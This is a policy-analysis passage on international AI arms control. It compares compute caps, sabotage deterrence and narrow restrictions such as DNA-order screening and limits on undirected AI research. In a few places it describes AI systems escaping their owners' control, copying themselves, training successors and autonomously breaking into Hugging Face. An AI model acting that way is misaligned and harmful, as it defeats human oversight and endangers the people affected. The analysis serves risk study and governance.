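Emery-Xu and colleagues support the rule with a list of some 40 arms control treaties, but the list has gaps and inconsistencies. It omits the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it records satellites and similar national methods as the means of verifying the biological weapons treaty, although their article says that treaty has no verification provisions. The list also includes two agreements under which major powers accepted foreign inspectors: the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans a whole class of weapons, and the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between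 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

These cases nevertheless fit the narrower rule about substitutes. After 1963 the superpowers tested their bombs underground, and after 1987 they still had missiles on submarines and aircraft, and long-range missiles in silos. The record suggests that major powers will give up a weapon, and even let inspectors in, when they have another that serves the same purpose.

### A technology that threatens its owner

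The rule may not hold for a weapon that endangers the state that builds it. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the risk of infecting one's own side as one reason biological weapons had little military value. The same reasoning applies with more force to an AI system its builders cannot control, so a government that believed Scher's account of superintelligence would have little military use for it.

But the Soviet programme shows that a government may pursue something that endangers its own country if it thinks it can manage the danger. This mistake is easier to make with AI, because each new model might bring an advantage and nobody knows which one would be too capable to control. Two rivals could both fear superintelligence and still race to build the most capable system short of it.

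Nuclear weapons might serve as a partial substitute for AI, much as they did for biological weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or block every missile fired in retaliation. The attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep some systems off every network. If he is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI would still be safe from invasion, but it could lose a great deal through other conflicts, such as cyberattacks and conventional wars over smaller stakes.

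In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A president who wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise the country's nuclear weapons might still attack first.

### What AI is worth to armed forces today

The clearest evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Ferguson (2026) reports in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, and that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. Ukrainian forces rely heavily on AI to pick out targets from satellite images, drone footage and hacked cameras. His piece is an opinion essay, and many of its figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have good reason to publicise success.

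Most of these figures measure the value of drones, with or without AI. The software that helps a drone recognise a vehicle is far smaller than a frontier model, so a cap of 10²⁴ operations would hardly affect it. States could therefore accept a general limit and still keep most of the AI that has proved useful in battle. Ferguson expects this to change, because no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. He thinks large military models running in huge data centres will direct them instead, which would give major powers a direct interest in the largest models.

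Frontier models have already shown their value for cyberattacks. Agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them, and a military would want the same ability under its own control.

Official statements show that governments expect military gains from AI. According to Ferguson, the Pentagon published a "drone dominance" plan in December 2025 to make 300,000 drones by 2027. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI, an agreement that assumes both countries will use AI in such decisions. Neither government says in these statements that an army needs the most capable general model, but Bessent's insistence that the United States "must stay ahead" is hard to reconcile with giving up the lead.

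Ferguson thinks AI arms control would be unwise as well as unlikely to succeed, since it would need every country to comply and software is easy to hide. His argument is convincing for armed drones, whose parts and designs are already widespread, but less convincing for training frontier models, which still requires tens of thousands of chips.

Advanced AI does not, then, meet the condition that no leading state's security should depend on the controlled item. That could change if both governments trusted their nuclear weapons to protect them whatever happened in AI, or became convinced that the next generation of models would be dangerous to their owners. A treaty would have trouble producing either belief, because leaders would need to hold it before they signed.

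### Limiting who has AI or how far it goes

States can restrict a technology by stopping it from spreading to new owners or by stopping the leading owners from developing it further. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts spread. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and sends inspectors to the others to check that they build none. A compute cap would stop the leading owners of AI from developing it further.

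Emery-Xu and colleagues find much better precedents for stopping a technology from spreading to more states. Powerful states like such rules because the rules preserve their lead. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. Officials can track goods that cross borders without inspecting a rival's laboratories. Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version for AI "NPT+". A few states would develop the technology under agreed norms of use, and the rest would agree not to develop it in return for a share of the benefits, perhaps through online access to models.

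Under the Montreal Protocol, the largest producers cut first, and developing countries had ten more years to comply. An AI agreement on the NPT+ model would instead leave the largest developers free to continue, so it would not be a general limit.

NPT+ would be enough only if the race among the leaders became less dangerous over time. This happened to some extent with nuclear weapons. Once a state could retaliate after any attack, each extra warhead added little, and Washington and Moscow could agree to reduce their arsenals. If each advance in AI keeps bringing a large advantage, the leaders will keep taking risks to get it. Efforts to stop the spread of advanced AI may also fail if countries need the same chips for ordinary business, or if someone publishes a dangerous model's weights.

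Emery-Xu and colleagues give five things to examine when a limit applies to the leaders themselves. Each can be posed as a question about a compute cap.

| Question | Answer for a compute cap in 2026 |
|---|---|
| How long would others take to discover a violation? | Probably less than the building time for a large new site, but perhaps forever for a few hundred hidden chips |
| How long would the violator take to break out, that is, to gain a decisive advantage? | Unknown, but 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days |
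| Could others stop the violation in that time? | Possibly, by cyberattack or force |
| Where would each state stand if the agreement collapsed? | The leader might find that its rival had caught up |
| Is there a path from the present to the agreement? | It is harder to find when one side is well ahead |

The first three questions fit together. An agreement is safe against a given violation only if

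time to discover + time to stop < time to break out

If inspectors visited every 90 days and a 29-day run started at a random point between visits, the chance of a visit during the run would be about 32 percent (29 ÷ 90). Permanent monitors who reported a violation within two days would leave other states at least 27 days to stop the run, plus any time the violator needed to turn the new model into a usable weapon. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could safely take much longer to detect and stop violations, because no country could use a stock of coolant to dominate the others.

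The fourth question would worry the country in the lead. An American government would ask whether Chinese chipmakers had used the pause to catch up, because if the treaty then collapsed, the United States could be worse off than if it had never signed. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such limits are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will win. That favours an early agreement, but the American government already believes it is ahead.

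The other options are dominance by one country, which needs nobody else's consent, and an international monopoly. The monopoly is modelled on the American Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which concluded that inspections alone could not make rival states feel safe and proposed putting all uranium and thorium under an international body, starting with the mines. For AI, only a shared laboratory would have large clusters, so inspectors would need to confirm only that nobody else had one, without working out what each cluster was computing. But the 1946 plan failed, and whoever gained control of the laboratory would have enormous power.

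Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, make the more modest proposal that a cartel of leading states and companies require military systems to carry distinctive hardware or markings, which others could then monitor. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms are often identical and inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Their proposal might make later limits on military AI possible, but it would not slow the development of general models.

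### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest building a shared AI laboratory somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy it if another tried to seize control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies a similar idea to each country's own projects. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They argue that any major power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the project succeeded, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if it went out of control, it could kill them. Either prospect gives other states a reason to sabotage the project.

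The result would be what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a dangerous project could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since each side would expect this, neither would start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. To keep that situation stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside.

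Unlike the ozone model, this route does not need a substitute, a shared scientific assessment or a fund, and a state can be deterred without its consent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that threats of sabotage may become the default. It cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's atomic work in the Second World War. In the first two cases, a much stronger power attacked a weaker one, and North Korea still built a bomb. The third took place during a war. None of the cases shows two nuclear powers at peace deterring each other in this way.

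AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the most damaging objection, that a rival's progress is harder to watch than the proposal assumes. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded, based on a guess. Suppose a rival has a dangerous project in 5 percent of years, and an intelligence service notices 90 percent of those projects but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Over a century, the service would give about 4.5 correct warnings and 9.5 false ones, so a government that acted on every warning would be wrong about two times in three.

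A more cautious government would wait for better evidence and might then act too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* compares sabotage without a treaty with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Both assume that outsiders can spot dangerous progress and stop it in time, but sabotage without a treaty has no inspectors to help.

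Deterrence could also weaken as targets become harder to reach. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI made the leading projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a dangerously unstable situation. A state might doubt that a rival would risk nuclear war to delay its training run, especially if the fastest builders could replace a data centre in about four months. The state could also keep copies of its models elsewhere. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, on the whole rejects the idea that the threat of sabotage would deter states.

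The main reply, in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, is that building superintelligence would push states towards conflict whether or not anyone adopted this strategy. That is a fair point against critics who compare the strategy with a peaceful world. But governments that agreed to a limit backed by inspections would face the same tensions with much better information. A treaty would also need some of the measures meant to keep the threats stable, such as clear red lines and access to data centres, so two governments that arranged them would already have solved part of the verification problem.

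## Testing narrow restrictions against the same conditions

Governments that refuse to limit AI development as a whole may still accept a narrow restriction on one use, one capability or one kind of system. A few such restrictions are already law, while others are only diplomatic statements or proposals. The conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success help show which restrictions could work, but a restriction can meet most of these conditions and still fail to address the largest danger.

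### Human control of nuclear launches

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement together before.

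The commitment is a one-sentence political statement that does not define human control or provide for inspections or penalties. Read literally, it stops a machine from ordering a launch by itself but lets both countries use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. A president who had only an AI system's warning and ten minutes to act on it would have very little control over the decision, but would still comply with the commitment. American policy was already somewhat stricter. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that three weeks before the Lima meeting, Biden restated that a human should stay "in the loop" both for informing decisions on nuclear use and for carrying them out.

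Outsiders cannot check this promise, because any software that broke it would be inside a country's most secret systems. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Soviet breach of the biological weapons treaty, which also lacked formal inspections, stayed hidden until defectors exposed it. The nuclear statement may need less checking, since a government that let software launch its missiles would also endanger itself.

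### The European ban on sexual imagery

The EU's ban is far more detailed. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not consented. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

A company breaks the law if it sells a system intended to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from an ordinary image generator and the company has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These could include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the forbidden purpose. Companies may still develop the underlying technical ability. The rule on adult imagery does not cover cartoonish depictions and some medical uses.

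National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. They can impose fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services.

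*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" sites, which remove the clothes from people in photographs, still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The testers uploaded an AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photo. No site rejected it for its content, and six returned a nude image for free.

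The test does not quite prove a violation, because the rule on adult imagery protects identifiable people, and a site could in theory block photos of real people. But the sites seem to rely mainly on asking users to confirm that they have consent. This is unlikely to be enough, since under the regulation a system built for intimate images should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Mantzarlis suggests letting testers lawfully use photos that real people have donated for testing.

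Results from a ban's first morning are a poor measure of its eventual effect, but some obstacles will last. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) find in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm comes from small sites, often outside the EU, while European law places its strongest duties on the largest platforms. At least two of the nudifier sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba that any new site could download. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Austria and two other member states have not set up the authority that should enforce the AI Act.

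### DNA orders and pathogen design

A design for a virus is harmless until someone turns it into physical DNA or RNA, which laboratories commonly order from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check the customer before filling, delaying or refusing the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to use it.

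Many of the major DNA synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily. In the United States, a new federal policy covers federally funded science, but Congress would have to extend it to everyone else, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have a bill that would require the government to act on screening, and the House has a narrower one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the EU and New Zealand.

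In a June 2026 open letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined others in calling for mandatory screening in the United States. They gave up little by supporting it, because the burden would fall mainly on the DNA companies.

A restriction could also apply earlier, to the AI tools that design biological sequences or to the data used to train them. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some developers have limited themselves. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its open-weight model of DNA. But public databases contain many of the missing sequences, so someone could download the model and train it further on them.

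### AI research without human direction

Another proposal would stop AI systems from doing AI research without human direction, for fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can check them. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In The Korea Times, Miailhe suggests only that the United States and China add recursive self-improvement to the agenda of their talks, which would fall far short of either country accepting a rule.

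"Human direction" could mean that a researcher approves every experiment, approves each large training run, or merely sets a goal for the month. Approving every experiment could soon become a formality. If AI agents proposed 500 experiments a day, one reviewer working eight hours would have less than a minute for each. Approving only large training runs would be more practical, but the agents could do a lot of research between approvals.

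A rule could instead cover any model that tests show can do AI research alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and includes AI development among the dangerous capabilities that tests might cover. It adds that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. It cites Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He proposes starting from a result that would convince policymakers and working backwards to design the test. For AI research, the test might be whether a model left alone for a month with a fixed budget could train a better successor than a team of engineers could.

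Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because an agent following instructions and an agent choosing its own experiments can run the same code on the same chips. The difference would appear mostly in a company's internal records, which outsiders could see only with the company's permission.

### Comparing the restrictions

The table combines cost and the gain from unilateral restraint under "Worth doing alone", because a state has little reason to wait for others if a restriction is cheap and useful. The last row assumes a cap of 10²⁴ operations, as in the two draft treaties. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for international rules ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. A higher cap would affect fewer developers and make violations easier to detect, but would allow more capable models.

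| Restriction | Clear definition | Few producers | Substitute | Visible violations | Agreed harm | Time for correction | Worth doing alone | No military need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Could be made true: spell out the human's role | Met: nine nuclear states | Met: people can decide | Not met: secret software | Met: both fear a mistaken launch | Not met: one launch may be final | Met: already American policy | Met: neither was about to automate |
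| EU ban on sexual imagery | Met: detailed legal text | Not met: many small sites | Met: image tools with safeguards | Could be made true: donated test photos | Met: many known victims | Met: harm grows image by image | Met: the EU acted alone | Met: no military use |
| Screening of DNA orders | Could be made true: guidance on function | Could be made true: needs China | Met: lawful orders still arrive | Could be made true: test orders | Met: the pathogens are known dangers | Not met: one release may be enough | Met: cheap, and useful alone | Met: states can make their own DNA |
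| Limits on pathogen design tools or data | Could be made true: list the excluded data | Not met: some models are public | Could be made true: filtering, if it scales | Not met: small training runs | Could be made true: larger uplift studies | Not met: nobody can recall copies | Could be made true: cheap if filtering scales | Met: states have renounced the weapons |
| Limits on undirected AI research | Not met: "direction" is unclear | Met: about a dozen leading developers | Met: supervised research, for now | Not met: looks like permitted work | Not met: experts disagree | Not met: progress may speed up | Not met: a rival could pull ahead | Not met: leaders want the lead |
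| General compute cap | Met: for a year or two | Could be made true: control chip sales | Not met: only partial ones | Not met: small clusters blend in | Not met: no agreed link to extinction | Not met: one failure may be final | Not met: neither power acts as if it were | Not met: security may depend on it |

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because one failed test can matter more than several passes. The EU ban passes nearly every test, but it may have little effect if new sites keep opening abroad. The nuclear statement fails the test for visible violations, yet it may hold because neither side wants to break it.

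### Judging DNA screening

The verdicts on DNA screening are some of the most debatable. The definition of what to screen for is changing. Older screening looks for sequences that resemble those of known dangers, but a newly designed sequence might have the same effect without resembling them closely. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that the American standard would change on 13 October to cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. When Ram wrote, the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised before the change.

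"Could be made true" seems fair, because companies can already compare sequences, and with good guidance they would know what else to catch. A stricter reading would be "not met", since nobody can reliably predict the effect of every new sequence. The answer could also be a more generous "met" if a list of known pathogens is enough to begin with, just as the Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals in 1987.

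The difficulty with producers is that a customer refused by one company can try another. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. If 90 percent of all providers screened well, an attacker who chose one at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding one that did not, but an attacker who tried ten would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If 99 percent screened well, the chance across ten attempts would be less than 10 percent. This assumes that the attacker can keep trying, which would be harder if companies shared records of refused orders.

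Hopkins thinks American market-access requirements may lead foreign companies to screen without a treaty, because they would want to keep selling to American customers. These requirements would resemble the ozone treaty's trade limits. They are a good reason to expect wider screening, but companies that don't depend on American customers would feel little pressure. Someone who thought a single careless supplier could defeat the system would therefore mark this test "not met".

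Violations of DNA screening rules are easier to find than violations of most AI agreements. Without revealing that it was a test, a regulator could order a harmless sequence from a DNA supplier that a proper screen should catch. Like taking an air sample, and unlike inspecting a data centre, this needs no cooperation from the company. It would not reveal what people made on their own DNA-printing machines. The condition is therefore rated "could be made true", although ChinaTalk already calls screening "relatively verifiable".

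Agreement on the harm is unusually broad because nobody has to settle how much AI helps a novice. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI adds much to the danger of bioterrorism, want governments to control the materials. The condition most clearly not met is having time to correct mistakes, because a company can't take back a dangerous order once it has filled it, and one release might start a pandemic before anyone improved the rule.

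### What the acceptable restrictions leave out

The nuclear statement was appealing largely because it required neither side to change its plans. Sullivan said the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control of its weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control "a good place to start". A rule against something nobody plans to do has little immediate effect, but it could matter later. If a government feared that a surprise attack might kill its leaders, it could be tempted to automate retaliation, and the statement would make that choice harder to defend.

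The EU ban on nudifier apps shows that states sometimes restrict technologies they were not already avoiding. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about three million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, or roughly three a second. The EU was therefore trying to stop something popular and profitable. But European governments did not need nudifier apps to defend themselves or keep up with China, so they gave up nothing of strategic value by banning them.

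Loss of control is different because the capabilities that make it possible are the ones companies and armed forces want. The narrower rules might still limit the damage. An AI system that had escaped its owners' control and was trying to make a pathogen would probably have to order DNA, and good screening should stop that order just as it would stop a person's. Human control of nuclear launches would close another route to catastrophe.

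These rules would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face using exposed credentials and ordinary software. Nor would they stop a system from copying itself onto other computers or training a more capable successor. A limit on undirected AI research directly addresses the training of successors, but it passes only two of the tests in the table. The restrictions that states could accept most easily would protect particular targets but leave companies free to build systems that nobody can control.

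### Whether to start narrow

Supporters of narrow rules argue that states could widen them later. Miailhe uses the ozone treaties as his model. In his account, states first agreed on shared definitions and a forum, then set binding limits once the evidence was undeniable. That order is roughly right, but the evidence was much less settled when states signed the Protocol than he implies.

The EU ban is a recent example of a restriction being added to a law quickly. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain it, and the member states' governments first added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament added a similar ban to its own position. The ban applied less than eleven months after the period covered by the Grok estimate, while the Montreal Protocol was signed 28 months after the paper on the ozone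 hole.

Lawmakers could move fast partly because the AI Act already had a list of prohibited practices, penalties for breaking it and a duty to review it. According to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a notice on a Portuguese government site, the Commission identified the gap in the list in its annual report but also referred to the political agreement of 7 May to fill it, so the agreement came before the report. Public anger probably did more than the review to start the change, which the existing law then made easier to complete. An international treaty would be slower to amend than EU law, because the EU already has institutions that can bind its members.

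Diplomacy between the United States and China is weaker evidence. The agreement Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit covers more than the 2024 statement, but nothing shows that the statement led to the agreement.

The opposing claim is that narrow rules use up political will. Ministers have limited time, and voters who see a government ban one use of AI may think it has dealt with AI as a whole. The regulation that banned nudifiers also postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed simplifying the AI Act before anyone added the ban, so the ban did not cause this retreat, although it could look like a popular measure meant to make up for weaker rules elsewhere.

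The early restrictions on CFC spray cans support the claim better. They covered the use the public knew best, and producers then promoted other uses and stopped looking for substitutes. The bans did not prevent a treaty, and may even have made American companies more eager to see foreign rivals regulated, but they did not steadily expand into a wider limit.

The Montreal Protocol's first controls were mild, but they applied to the chemicals doing most of the damage, so the parties could later deepen the cuts using the same units, reports and customs checks. The spray-can bans were strict but covered only one use. Most narrow AI restrictions resemble the spray-can bans, so the Protocol gives little reason to expect them to grow into a general limit. It is a better precedent for a mild rule on frontier training itself.

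Scholefield and colleagues propose something similar, a treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Training could otherwise continue, so the treaty would at first demand less than a ban. But auditors would measure the same operations and visit the same companies as under a compute cap. The United States and China would still have to accept the network's power to pause development, and the tests auditors would rely on are not yet good enough to show that a model is safe.

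A narrow restriction is more likely to lead to a wider one if it leaves behind records, inspectors or legal powers that the wider one would need. DNA screening would help protect against pandemics, which is reason enough to adopt it, but its inspectors would learn little about training runs. A rule on undirected AI research would be more useful for a wider restriction because it would require people inside frontier companies who could see what AI agents were doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to accept independent evaluators. Governments could make that promise binding and have the evaluators report how much research AI systems do without direction, before trying to agree on how much to allow.
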